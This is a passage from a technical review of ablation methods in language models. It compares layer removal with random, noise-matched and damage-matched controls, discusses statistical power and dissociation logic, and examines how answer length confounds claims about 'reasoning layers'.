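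Maths results also vary with the test. On MathQA, a multiple-choice test, removing one layer from Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by at most 6 points, and the losses were spread over early and middle layers. On GSM8K, which requires written solutions, the largest drops were 60 points or more. The tests also differ in difficulty and chance level, so the difference in format may not explain the whole gap. Still, an experimenter who used only MathQA would have little reason to call any layer critical for maths.

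Other tasks depend on other layers. When Llama-3.1-8B had to look up a value by its key, removing one of the first few layers lowered its score by up to 80 points, while removing a later layer barely changed it. The older LLaMA-1 7B also needed layers 8 and 10 for this task.

Qwen3-8B lost more than 50 points on GSM8K without its most important layers, and layers 6, 23 and 35 stood out whether the prompt contained one solved example or four. The match with layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B is probably a coincidence, because Qwen3-8B is a different model and its 36 layers put layer 23 at a different relative depth.

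Removing certain attention heads from layer 35, the last layer of Qwen3-8B, lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 60 points, while removing most of the others had little effect. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* calls the critical heads "reasoning heads". However, the last layer's output leads directly to the choice of the next token, so these heads may be necessary for any written answer. To justify the name, the researchers would have to test the model without these heads on a writing task that needs no reasoning.

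The distilled version of Llama was slightly more robust than the base model when it lost a deep layer, but both remained sensitive in their early and middle layers. This broadly agrees with the stability Nepal and colleagues found. The study compares more tasks and scoring methods than theirs, but it includes no matched disturbances and doesn't report how many questions each curve is based on.

### A "core reasoning" map based on ten sentences

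*Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (Wietrzykowski, 2026) assigns a role to each of the 30 layers of SmolLM2-135M, a very small model. It labels layers 8 and 9 "core reasoning", layer 10 "deep reasoning" and layer 11 the "model brain". These labels are based only on perplexity on ten English sentences that state facts, define terms or describe things, none of which required the model to solve a problem.

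Wietrzykowski replaced each layer's weights with the average of its two neighbours' weights, rather than removing the layer. In a separate experiment on some of the layers, Wietrzykowski added random noise to the weights, with half their standard deviation. The intact model's perplexity was 22.6. The table gives the perplexity after each change for five of the layers.

| Layer | Label | Average of neighbours | Added noise |
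|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Padding | 24 | 21 |
| 8 | Core reasoning | 564 | 58 |
| 10 | Deep reasoning | 2,253 | 59 |
| 11 | Model brain | 14,355 | 4,323 |
| 29 | Redundant | 23 | 1,289 |

Layer 11 looks generically fragile, since both noise and averaged weights ruin ordinary text prediction. After the noise was added, retraining only that layer for 200 steps still left perplexity at 176. Layers 8 and 10 tolerate noise much better than they tolerate averaged weights. The model may need the particular computation in these two layers, or the noise may have been the milder disturbance, since the two disturbances were not equal in size.

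Layer 29 is the last layer and has only one neighbour, so the averaging formula cannot apply to it. The map lists exactly 0.0% damage for both layer 29 and layer 0, which suggests that their weights never changed. Noise in layer 29 did more damage than noise in any other tested layer except layer 11, so its "redundant" label is probably an artefact of the method.

Wietrzykowski acknowledges that layers classed as redundant may matter for tasks that the ten sentences don't cover. The same limitation applies to the layers classed as reasoning. The map shows large effects on perplexity and includes a rough second disturbance, but it cannot support a claim about reasoning because it includes no reasoning task.

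### Perplexity and maths accuracy in the same layers

Perplexity would still be useful for finding reasoning layers if it rose most where maths accuracy fell most. *The Perplexity Trap* (2026), the companion to *When Less is More*, tested this by removing each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For every removal it measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of encyclopedia text, and accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems. These are some of the results for Llama:

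| Layer removed | GSM8K accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 15.31 |
| 0 | 0% | 10,198 |
| 11 | 22% | 16.05 |
| 15 | 11% | 17.20 |
| 18 | 10% | 18.07 |
| 28 | 59% | 17.31 |
| 31 | 2% | 60.04 |

Removing layer 11 raised perplexity less than removing any other layer, yet it cut maths accuracy by more than half. Across all 32 layers, the rank correlation between the changes in perplexity and accuracy was −0.08 for Llama and 0.07 for Mistral, where 0 means no relationship and ±1 a perfect one. *The Perplexity Trap* concludes that perplexity gives no information about a layer's importance for reasoning.

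Removing layer 0, 1 or 31 from Llama ruined both perplexity and maths accuracy, so a very large rise in perplexity predicted a collapse in maths. Among the other 29 layers, the correlation between perplexity and maths accuracy is about +0.23. Layers whose removal raised perplexity more tended to reduce maths accuracy slightly less, although a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance with so few layers. Perplexity can identify layers that the model needs for everything, but it does not help find the layers that matter for maths in particular.

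Mishra saw a similar mismatch when comparing two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each with 118 of its 784 attention heads removed but with the heads chosen by a different method. One version predicted the text of worked solutions better than the other but scored about 20 points lower on GSM8K. With only three repeats, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy ran from −7 to 38 points, so this evidence is weak.

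Removing layer 15 or layer 28 from Llama raised perplexity to almost the same level, 17.20 and 17.31, but the model scored 11% on GSM8K without layer 15 and 59% without layer 28. The study was not designed to make this comparison, but the 48-point gap is about eight standard errors even with only 100 questions, so general damage, as measured by perplexity, cannot explain the loss at layer 15. This supports a special role for that layer in written maths, although noise in layer 15 might do the same harm as removing it.

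The rise from 48% to 59% without layer 28 is much less certain. *When Less is More* estimates a 95% interval of −3 to +25 points for the change, which includes zero. It still argues that the gain is real, because removing any one of several nearby layers also improved the score and Mistral showed a similar pattern. On this view, some late layers help with ordinary text but interfere with exact calculation.

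The gains from removing nearby layers are weaker evidence than they seem, because they are all measured against the same intact score of 48%, which has a standard error of 5 points. If that score was a few points too low by chance, every late layer would look harmful. The eight models that lacked one of layers 22 to 29 scored 50% on average, 2 points above the intact model. Their scores had a standard deviation of 5.5 points, and sampling error alone would produce about 5. If all eight had a true accuracy of 50% and independent errors, the best of them would still score about 57% on average.

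Mistral doesn't show the same pattern either. Removing its layer 29 raised the score by 4 points, but removing a single layer between 22 and 29 lowered it by about 6 points on average. The results for Llama fit a simpler explanation, that most of its late layers matter little for GSM8K. Running the intact model and the model without layer 28 on all 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set would probably settle whether the gain is real, because it would reduce the standard error of the difference from 7 points to about 2.

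## Random and matched perturbations as controls

Removing layer 15 from Llama-3.1-8B ruins its written maths, but adding noise to the same layer might do so too. To test this, a researcher has to choose which property of the removal the noise should match. It can be the number of layers affected, the distance the residual stream moves, the directions disturbed, or the harm to ordinary text prediction. These choices rule out different explanations, and some make the control so mild that almost any layer would look load-bearing by comparison.

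### Building the controls

The simplest control is to remove randomly chosen layers instead. The researcher picks as many random layers as the tested set contains, removes them by the same method, scores the model on the same questions, and repeats this with new random sets. If removing the tested layers does no more damage than removing random ones, the number of layers removed is enough to explain the result. If it does more damage, the depth of the tested layers could still be the reason, because most models cannot work without their first layers. A stricter control is to remove, instead of each tested layer, a random one a few places above or below it.

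For a target smaller than a layer, such as a few attention heads or neurons, the random set can come from the same layer and type of component. That holds depth constant, but the target units may still write larger vectors to the stream than their neighbours. Size seems to matter for whole layers. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, Borobia and colleagues found that removing the layers that changed the stream most tended to reduce accuracy most (a correlation of 0.55). Layer 0, whose output is about twice as long as the stream it enters, may account for part of that correlation.

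A norm-matched control holds size fixed. Removing layer $l$ moves the stream by $-f_l(h_l)$, a distance of $\lVert f_l(h_l) \rVert$. To move it equally far in a random direction, the researcher draws a vector $z$ of independent normal numbers, scales it to length one, and adds it at the right length to the intact output:

$$u = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert}, \qquad h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l) + \lVert f_l(h_l) \rVert\, u.$$

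In the earlier example with a stream of two numbers, the layer's output $(0.5, -0.8)$ has length 0.94. If $u$ is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the noise is $(0.57, 0.75)$, and the next layer receives $(3.07, 0.95)$ instead of $(2.5, 0.2)$. Removing the layer gives $(2, 1)$, which is equally far from $(2.5, 0.2)$.

If the noise replaces the output instead of adding to it, the perturbation no longer matches removal in size. The stream loses one vector and gains another of the same length. In a space of thousands of dimensions the two are nearly perpendicular, so the stream moves about $\sqrt{2}$ times as far as it does under removal. The choice between a fresh $u$ for every token and one $u$ for all of them can also affect the match, because attention can partly average out independent noise over many tokens but not a vector that they all share.

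Covariance-matched noise matches both the size of the layer's output and the directions in which it usually varies. The researcher records the layer's outputs on many tokens, computes their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, factors it as $\Sigma = LL^\top$, then multiplies white noise $z$ by $L$ and rescales the result to the right length. The noise is then large in directions where the output normally varies a lot and small in unused ones. For vectors of 3,072 numbers, $\Sigma$ has about 4.7 million distinct entries, so a good estimate requires many thousands of tokens.

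Resample ablation, which replaces the layer's output with its output on another prompt, can also serve as a control. If the swap does no harm, the layer only has to add something typical, which suggests upkeep. If it does as much harm as removing the layer, the layer supplies something particular to the current problem. Heavy damage from a swapped output therefore counts in favour of a load-bearing role, whereas heavy damage from noise leaves that role in doubt. The result also depends on the other prompt. If the task is arithmetic, an output from another sum removes only information about the particular numbers, while one from a news story removes all information about sums.

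The last control equalises general damage. The researcher measures perplexity with the layer removed, then adds random noise to the intact model and adjusts the noise level until perplexity matches. Perplexity generally rises with the noise, so a few rounds of bisection are enough. The researcher then tests both damaged models on maths. The earlier comparison of Llama without layer 15 and Llama without layer 28 also matched general damage, though by accident, because the two models happened to have nearly equal perplexity. Their maths scores differed by 48 points.

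| Control | What it holds equal | Explanation it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random layers | Number of layers | Losing any layers in this number is enough | Depth and size |
| Random units in the same layer | Depth, number and type of unit | Losing any such units at this depth is enough | Size of what the units write |
| Norm-matched noise | Distance the stream moves | Any push of this size is enough | Direction |
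| Covariance-matched noise | Distance and usual directions | Any disturbance in these directions is enough | If the noise does harm, whether it drowned out a needed signal |
| Another input's output | A realistic output of the same layer | The layer only has to add something typical | What the particular content is for |
| Damage-matched noise | Rise in perplexity | General damage is enough | Damage that perplexity does not register |

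### Why equal-sized noise can be too weak

Noise is isotropic if it favours no direction, as in the norm-matched control. In high dimensions, very little of it lands where it would do harm. Later layers read the stream along particular directions. If $v$ is one of these directions, with length one, and $u$ is a random unit vector in $d$ dimensions, then on average

$$(u \cdot v)^2 = \frac{1}{d}.$$

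The noise therefore typically has a component along $v$ equal to $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length. For Llama-3.2-3B, where $d$ is 3,072, that is 1.8%. If later layers use ten directions, the noise's combined component along them is about $\sqrt{10/3072}$, or 5.7%, of its length.

Suppose a layer writes mostly in those ten directions. Removing it eliminates nearly all of its contribution to what later layers read, while isotropic noise of the same length hardly changes what they read. The noise would have to be about 17.5 times as long to disturb those directions as much as removal. Removal would therefore do more damage than isotropic noise at almost any layer that writes in a few important directions, including one that does only upkeep.

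The invented layer B could be such a case. The model scored 20% on maths with layer B removed and 80% under matched noise. If that noise was isotropic, and covariance-matched noise lowered the score to 25%, the perturbation contrast would shrink from 60 points to 5 and layer B would look like layer C.

Covariance-matched noise can make a load-bearing layer look generically fragile, because it can drown out a signal the model needs, as with layer C. If removing a layer does much more damage than the noise, that is good evidence that the layer is load-bearing. Equal damage is weak evidence either way, and in that case it is more useful to compare against replacing the layer's output with its output on another input.

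### How many random draws are enough

A single random draw may be unusually harmful or unusually harmless, so researchers need a null distribution from many draws. Suppose that they run $n$ random controls and that $k$ of them do at least as much damage as the tested removal. If the tested layer were just another draw from the same pool, it would be equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks. The one-sided p-value is therefore

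$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+1}.$$

With $n$ control draws, $p$ can't be smaller than $1/(n+1)$, even if the tested removal does more damage than every control. The smallest possible $p$ is 0.25 with three draws, 0.05 with 19 and 0.01 with 99.

Researchers often use three random draws. Borobia and colleagues did so for their accuracy controls, as did Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, where they damaged small models and scored the output for symptoms of aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke. In one experiment, they zeroed the key matrices, which help determine where attention looks, in the first 13 layers of Gemma-3-1B-IT. The average length of the model's answers fell from 27.4 to 2.9. When they zeroed the same number of random weights instead, the average length was 27.3, with a standard deviation of 1.0 over the three draws.

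By rank alone, that result has a p-value of 0.25, which seems far too cautious for a gap of 24 standard deviations. A t-test on the same numbers gives about 0.001, but it assumes that damage from random lesions is normally distributed, and three draws are too few to check that.

Random removal is often an unreliable control because a random set may happen to include something vital. In an appendix experiment in Mishra's pruning study, removing one random attention head lowered the score by 45 points. If one head in a hundred were that important, three draws of a single head would miss all such heads 97% of the time, and random removal would look harmless. A draw that did include one would dominate the average. When a few draws can have such large effects, researchers should report every draw, or at least the median and the worst case, instead of a mean and standard deviation.

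Searching for the most damaging layer requires a stricter test. If a researcher tests all 32 layers of a model and reports the worst, a standard correction divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by 32, and reaching the lower threshold takes at least 639 random draws. Alternatively, the researcher can apply the same search to the control by taking the worst of 32 results from each random run.

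A comparison can mislead when one side gets more tries than the other. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, added noise to the weights of LLaVA 1.6, a model that takes images as input, and compared its naming errors with those of 278 people with aphasia. For each person they searched 4,000 combinations of layer, share of units and noise level, with 50 random draws of each. The best setting matched at least six of seven response categories for 97.8% of the people. Their significance test compares this with the 13.4% that a single random setting achieves, but a search this wide would beat a single try even if the model's errors had little in common with aphasia. In a fairer comparison, they gave both sides five tries per person, and real outputs of the damaged model matched 34.9% of the people while artificial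 error patterns matched 25.8%.

### Floor effects in a hybrid model

Even a large number of random draws doesn't help if performance has fallen to chance in every condition. Borobia and colleagues compared targeted with random removal in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a hybrid model whose 24 layers use two kinds of attention. They averaged accuracy over five tests, and used three random draws for accuracy and five for perplexity.

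| Layers removed | Accuracy, targeted | Accuracy, random | Perplexity, targeted | Perplexity, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | – | 7.6 | – |
| 18 (linear attention) | 20.2% | 19.9% | 268,337 | 1,748,920 |
| 6 (full attention) | 21.0% | 20.6% | 625 | 41,154 |

Guessing would average about 20% across the five tests, with about 25% on each of the four multiple-choice tests and zero on GSM8K. All four damaged conditions score within about a point of that average, so their accuracies would be similar whether or not the type of layer mattered. The similarity therefore can't support Borobia and colleagues' inference that the amount and position of the removed layers matter strongly, and not just their type.

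Perplexity has no such floor, and when 18 layers were removed, it was 6.5 times as high for random layers as for targeted ones. But a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, roughly 250,000 for Qwen3.5. Removing the targeted layers left the model at about that level. Removing random layers left it well above that level, which means it gave the correct tokens less probability on average than a uniform guess would. Neither model can predict text at all, so the 6.5-fold difference reveals little about what either set of layers does in a working model.

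The six-layer comparison avoids that problem but has another. Random removal looks 66 times as harmful as targeted removal, which Borobia and colleagues treat as a sign of redundancy, though they warn about the high variance. Nearly all of the random average comes from the one draw that contained layer 0. The other four draws averaged 350, below the 625 for targeted removal. A random set of six layers has a one-in-four chance of including layer 0, which is not among the six full-attention layers targeted for removal. If the researchers had excluded layer 0 from the random draws, random removal would probably have looked less harmful than targeted removal.

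A smaller lesion in Falcon-H1-0.5B, where the second mechanism in each layer is Mamba-2, is more informative. The intact model scored 56.8% on MMLU. Removing attention from the middle third of the layers lowered the score to 44.1%, and removing Mamba-2 from the same layers lowered it to 45.4%. The two lesions thus affect the same number of components at the same depth and reduce MMLU scores almost equally, leaving both well above chance. On GSM8K, however, the model's score fell from 40% to zero without the attention and to 28% without Mamba-2. With 50 questions in each condition, the difference is 0 correct answers against 14, which would be very unlikely if the two lesions were equally harmful. Middle-layer attention therefore seems to matter more for GSM8K than general damage would suggest, though GSM8K also requires a long written answer and MMLU doesn't.

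### Dose-response curves

Instead of removing a layer completely, a researcher can weaken it by degrees. With a dose $s$ between 0 and 1, the layer adds only part of its output:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + (1-s)\, f_l(h_l).$$

A dose of $s = 0$ leaves the model intact, and $s = 1$ removes the layer. The matched noise at the same dose is $s\,\lVert f_l(h_l) \rVert\, u$. The researcher can plot accuracy against $s$ for both the removal and the noise, then compare the curves at doses where accuracy is still well above the floor. If both curves drop at low doses, the layer is probably fragile. If accuracy falls steadily as the layer's output is scaled down but stays high under covariance-matched noise, the task is more likely to need the layer's particular computation.

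The picture-naming experiment has the most detailed curves for noise. It defined dose as the noise level multiplied by the share of affected units. Correct answers fell from 96.5% at the lowest dose to 0.6% at the highest, and half the answers were wrong at a dose of 0.73. Averaged over all doses, accuracy was 20.2% with noise in the first layer and 71.9% with noise in the last. Noise did much more damage in the early layers, as one would expect if these are generically fragile. But the experiment lacks a removal curve for each layer, so it can't show which layers the task needs for their particular computation.

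*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* multiplied the output of the keystone neurons described earlier by a range of factors in two Qwen2.5 models, where a factor of 1 leaves the model unchanged. Average performance fell steeply with fairly small changes in either direction. Applying the same factors to an equal number of random neurons left performance fairly stable, with drops mainly at extreme values. Amplifying a neuron removes none of its information, so the steep loss above 1 suggests the model is sensitive to any change in the strength of the keystone neurons' signals.

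Matching perturbations by the percentage of weights removed can mislead when layers differ in size. Roll and colleagues zeroed growing shares of the weights in several layers of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Zeroing 25% of the weights in the MLPs' gate matrices made 41% of outputs fall into repetition, compared with only 2% for the attention key matrices, where the rate stayed near normal until 75% of the weights were zeroed. But the gate matrices are many times larger than the key matrices, so the same percentage removes many more weights. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the peak shift in the residual stream was also about ten times as large for MLP damage as for key damage. Plotting the repetition rate against the distance the residual stream moves would be a fairer comparison.

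### When targeted damage exceeds random damage

The gap between targeted and random damage is widest for the keystone neurons. The researchers found them by running each model on just four prompts, one each for general knowledge, maths, code and a second language. They ranked neurons by how strongly they activated on all four, then removed increasing numbers from the top of the ranking until the model collapsed. A neuron here means a row or column of any weight matrix, including those in attention. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct collapsed after losing 90 neurons, or 0.0072% of the total, and Qwen3-8B after losing 126. The table gives accuracy in %. MGSM has grade-school maths problems in several languages, and EvalPlus tests coding.

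| Model | Neurons removed | MMLU | MATH-500 | MGSM | EvalPlus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 71.3 | 49.6 | 79.2 | 53.2 |
| | 90 keystone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 90 random | 70.6 | 48.6 | 77.0 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 82.1 | 94.2 | 84.2 | 66.9 |
| | 126 keystone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | 126 random | 82.4 | 63.8 | 85.6 | 65.1 |

The number of neurons removed can't explain Llama's collapse, because the model survived the random removal of more than a thousand times as many. The type of weight matrix they came from can't explain it either. When the researchers drew all the random neurons from one type at a time, Llama's MATH-500 score never fell below 45%. Removing neurons with unusually large weights also didn't reproduce the collapse. The size of the lost signal remains a possible explanation, because the selection method picks neurons for their high activity. The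 researchers could test this by removing other neurons with the same total activity or adding noise of the same norm.

A score of zero on MMLU is far below chance, which suggests that the damaged models gave no readable answer. But in Qwen3-8B, removing the keystone neurons raised perplexity on web text only from 15.7 to 19.5, much less than a general loss of language would.

Removing 126 random neurons from Qwen3-8B lowered its MATH-500 score by 30 points but did not lower its MMLU or MGSM scores. If a researcher had picked those neurons because they were thought to support competition maths, the result would have looked like good evidence for that role. The same pattern appeared in every Qwen3 and DeepSeek-distilled model in the study, with losses of 14 to 37 points on MATH-500. The other models lost at most 6 points. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-distilled models often write long solutions, which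 give small disturbances more chances to cause an error. A comparison across tasks for selected neurons therefore needs the same comparison for random neurons as a control.

In the artificial aphasias, how much more harm a targeted lesion does than random damage depends on the measure. Zeroing the key matrices left answers about a ninth as long as those after random damage, and zeroing the gate matrices left only punctuation. Yet 80% of the answers showed at least one symptom of aphasia with the key matrices zeroed, compared with 83% after random damage. When another model rescored the answers for ten of the symptoms, the rates were 20% with the key matrices zeroed, 17% after random damage and 20% for the intact model. This score is no use for comparing lesions, because it doesn't distinguish an intact model from one that can barely write three words.

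The random lesions were also rather weak. They zeroed as many weights as the targeted lesion, but scattered zeros leave every matrix mostly working, whereas fully zeroing a matrix stops one step of the computation. Roll and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing equal numbers of weights doesn't mean equal disturbance. They therefore compared MLP lesions with attention lesions that changed the model's next-token probabilities and final internal state by about the same amount. The symptom profiles still differed across 96 such pairs in two models, with a median distance of 27 percentage points over all symptoms combined.

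Each profile comes from only 20 prompts, so most of the distance between two individual lesions may be noise. In a separate check with ten symptoms, two random lesions of the same component differed by 13.5 points on average, while a key lesion and an MLP lesion differed by 17.3. The main comparison, which averages over 360 combinations of model, layer and dose, is better evidence of a real difference between the two kinds of component, though a small one of 3.7 points.

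### When random damage does as well

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the choice of units mattered. They added noise only to the units in each layer that responded most during picture naming, and compared the result with adding noise to the same number of random units. Under a stricter score than the best of 50 draws, noise in the most responsive units matched 58.3% of the people with aphasia, and noise in random units matched 59.4%. They conclude that the match depends on the layer, the share of units and the noise level, and not on which units receive the noise.

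The comparison could easily miss a difference because the random and chosen sets overlapped. The share of affected units ranged from 10% to 100%. At 60%, a random set would contain about 60% of the chosen units, and at 100% the two sets were identical. The supplement is also inconsistent about the result for random units. It lists 59.4% as the result of the 20 draws in this comparison, but elsewhere it lists 59.4% for all 50 draws and 62.9% for 20. If 62.9% is used, the gap would be 4.6 points instead of 1.1.

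In an earlier round with 81 people, the choice of units seemed to matter more when the researchers set weights to zero than when they added noise. Different random draws of units matched 48 to 81 people with zeroed weights and 74 to 81 with noise. So random units may do as well as chosen ones under one kind of damage but not another.

An attention head that appears special looks less so when compared with other heads in its layer. In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) built an agent around a frozen layer of Gemma 4 31B for a simulated cube-moving task. One of the layer's heads, L26.28, stood out because it attends to repeated words in English text and matters when the model copies strings of bits. Zeroing it lowered the agent's success rate from 63.3% to 10.0%. Zeroing another head in the same layer lowered it to 46.7%, so the drop from zeroing L26.28 was 3.2 times as large.

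That ratio is unstable, because each condition had 30 attempts and the control's drop amounts to 5 of them. Across five separately trained agents, the average ratio was 1.8. With only one control head, a rank-based p-value can't fall below 0.5, and this one was chosen for its low copying score rather than at random. Bektursun then zeroed each of the layer's 32 heads in turn, and L26.28 ranked fourth by damage, which gives a p-value of 4/32, or 0.125, against the other 31 heads. Adjusting for the size of each head's output weights left its rank unchanged. L26.28 is among the more important heads in its layer, but zeroing any of three heads not identified as copying heads did more damage.

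In Mistral, removing random heads caused a sharp drop in performance, as did removing the "logic" heads described earlier. The model was too sensitive to lesions of that size for the comparison to reveal much about the selected heads. A smaller lesion might have separated the two conditions, as it did in Falcon-H1.

Random controls matter for repairs as well as for damage. In a rescue experiment, researchers damage a model and then make a second change, such as removing one direction from the residual stream, to see whether the lost ability returns. In *Language Impairment as a Lens*, removing random directions often reversed the damage. A successful rescue is therefore weak evidence that a particular direction caused the impairment, unless it clearly outperforms a null distribution of random rescues.

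## Comparison tasks, answer length and output format

Removing random neurons from Qwen3-8B harmed its competition maths but not its MMLU score. A gap between two tasks is therefore weak evidence of specificity unless the tasks are about equally easy to disrupt. Maths tests usually require longer answers than the tests researchers compare them with, and a single mistake is usually more likely to ruin the score. The questions may also be harder.

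### Single and double dissociations

*Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* (Damasceno, 2010) points out that the spared task in a single dissociation may simply be easier, so a patient with fewer mental resources overall could show the same pattern.

Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* gives a well-known example of a double dissociation, in which two patients with reading disorders show opposite patterns. Patient KT could read all regular words and all non-words (invented but pronounceable strings), but only 47% of irregular words. Patient WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest non-words. If irregular words were just harder to read than non-words, WB should have had more trouble with them too.

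Some apparent double dissociations involve only one kind of damage. *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) describes two hypothetical patients who have lost 25% and 70% of some general capacity, such as attention. Performance on one task falls in proportion to the loss. Performance on the other stays near normal after a small loss and then drops steeply. The first patient therefore does better on the second task than on the first, and the second patient shows the reverse, even though they differ only in the amount of damage.

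The same can happen with layers. Suppose an intact model scores 80% on both maths and facts, and researchers remove one of three layers. The table gives invented accuracies as percentages.

| Layer removed | Maths | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| F | 60 | 78 |
| G | 25 | 10 |
| H | 75 | 40 |

Removing layer F harms maths more than facts, and removing layer G harms facts more than maths. But removing G does more harm than removing F on both tests, so G may just be more damaging to lose in general. Bullinaria calls this kind of pattern a resource artefact.

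Layers F and H provide better evidence. Removing F gives a lower maths score than removing H, but a higher facts score. Suppose both scores depended only on a single amount of damage $d$, and neither could rise as $d$ grew. The maths scores would then require $d_F > d_H$ and the facts scores $d_H > d_F$, a contradiction. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives the general form of this proof. Ruling out a single scale of damage therefore requires comparing the two layers on each task, rather than the two tasks within each layer.

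Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that two tasks use separate parts of a system. Bullinaria trained small neural networks on regular and irregular items and then damaged them. In networks without separate modules, regular items generally survived better, a single dissociation. But comparing common irregular items with rare regular ones could produce a strong double dissociation, because frequency also protects an item from damage.

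Bates and colleagues add that researchers need to know how strongly two scores normally correlate. If the correlation is 0.9 across patients, two very low scores may be typical of a severe lesion, while a moderate score on one test and a good score on the other may be unusual. They draw an ellipse that contains 95% of a reference population and look for patients outside it. Researchers can easily create a reference population for a language model by disturbing the model in hundreds of random ways and plotting the maths score against the facts score each time. They can then check whether the scores from disturbing the tested layer fall outside this cloud of points. This extends the null distribution from one task to two.

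Some papers already report double dissociations in language models. *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025) reports that disabling components linked to recall lowered factual accuracy by 15% and left reasoning unaffected, while disabling components linked to reasoning did the opposite. The paper used only 30 questions of each kind, so a 15% loss is four or five questions, and the test could miss a real loss of several points in the ability that seemed unaffected.

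*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example that tests language and physical reasoning with the same question, which avoids differences in length and format that could make one ability easier to test. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was asked to explain how ageing by heat affects a rubber band. With its "language neurons" lesioned, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes, whereas lesioning its "physical reasoning neurons" led to grammatical text with the wrong physics. However, this is a single question, chosen as an illustration.

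### Difficulty and answer length

The same disturbance to a layer can lower the score by different amounts on an easy test and a hard one. Suppose it lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 1 on every question, and that all questions within a test are equally hard. A score of 95% would fall to 87.5%, and a score of 60% would fall to 35.6%. The drop is 24.4 points on the harder test and 7.5 on the easier one, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the layer is specific to the harder task.

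Answer length can have a larger effect. Suppose that after a layer is disturbed, each token of an answer has a probability $s$ of surviving without a fatal mistake, and that these mistakes are independent. An answer of $n$ tokens then survives with probability $s^n$. With $s = 0.995$,

$$0.995^5 \approx 0.975, \qquad 0.995^{200} \approx 0.367.$$

A model that scores 80% on both tests when intact would fall to 78% on facts with five-token answers and to 29% on maths with 200-token solutions. The two scores would differ by 49 points even though the disturbance is equally likely to spoil any token.

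This calculation probably overstates the problem, because many tokens in a solution can change without affecting the result. If only one token in ten is critical, the 200-token solution has 20 critical tokens and is still correct 90% of the time. Models also sometimes correct their own mistakes. On the other hand, the mistakes may not be independent, since one wrong step can make the next more likely to be wrong.

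Nepal and colleagues' comparison of maths with TriviaQA is open to this objection. They told the Qwen models to reason step by step on maths problems, but to answer trivia questions "directly and concisely". They also required a maths answer to match the correct result, but counted a trivia answer as correct if any accepted answer appeared anywhere in the text, so a model that names the right person in its first sentence gets full credit even if the rest is nonsense.

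Some of their models received more similar prompts for the two tasks. For both tasks, the base Llama model was given the words "Let's think step by step", and the distilled models were asked to reason before answering. The TriviaQA losses were still much smaller than the maths losses. This is some evidence that answer length alone doesn't explain the difference, but the models may have written much less about a trivia question than about a maths problem even with the same instruction.

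The short-arithmetic test by Shrestha and colleagues is better evidence because removing one layer of Llama lowered accuracy even on the first token of the answer. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) also gives some evidence against a pure length effect. In pruned versions of Llama-2 70B, errors from pruning did not compound to hurt question answering when the model had to write many tokens. Deep layers seemed to matter more for reasoning tasks than for knowledge questions.

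Length and format can nevertheless change which layers seem important, as the three ways of scoring MMLU showed. Middle and deep layers mattered more for written answers, which *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* attributes to multi-step reasoning and consistency over long text. But the written version was also longer and required a readable answer, so the experiment can't show which of these factors explains the difference.

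### Pruning and long chains of thought

Long solutions should make even slight damage visible. If $s$ is 0.9995, a 200-token solution survives about 90% of the time, but an 8,000-token one less than 2%. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested how removing layers affects long reasoning chains in Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with extra training on 1,000 worked examples of reasoning.

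The experiments used three methods to reduce the number of layers. One removed the layers that changed the direction of the residual stream least, another removed layers from the end of the model but kept the last one, and the third merged similar neighbouring layers. The hardest test was AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems that can require thousands of tokens of reasoning. As the first method removed more layers from Qwen3-8B, the model's MMLU score fell gradually, but its AIME24 score dropped almost to zero once a tenth of the layers were gone.

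The abstract describes a collapse after the loss of "one or two layers", but removing a second layer hurt Qwen3-8B much more than removing the first. Wang and colleagues let the model reason for between 512 and 8,192 tokens before answering. The table shows Qwen3-8B's AIME24 accuracy, averaged over the three pruning methods, at their standard sampling temperature of 1.0.

| Layers removed | 512 tokens | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
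|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 36% | 45% |
| 2 | 8% | 11% | 15% |

Scores rose a little in both rows as the reasoning got longer, whereas simple compounding would predict a fall. Extra tokens add chances to solve the problem as well as chances to make a mistake. Removing the second layer also lowered the score by 27 points at the shortest limit, so the damage was not confined to very long reasoning. However, the written answer after the reasoning may still have been long, and the experiment did not compare these layers with random ones.

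Wang and colleagues also removed layers one at a time and found that almost every layer mattered on AIME24. They concluded that reasoning relies on many layers. Nepal and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from GSM8K and MATH-500, although one of their models was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from which s1.1-7B was made. The extra training may explain part of the difference. Long chains of reasoning may also amplify the small losses caused by removing any layer, while shorter solutions reveal only the largest losses. A layer's apparent importance would then depend on the length of the solutions as well as on what the layer does.

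### Circuits for tasks with one-token answers

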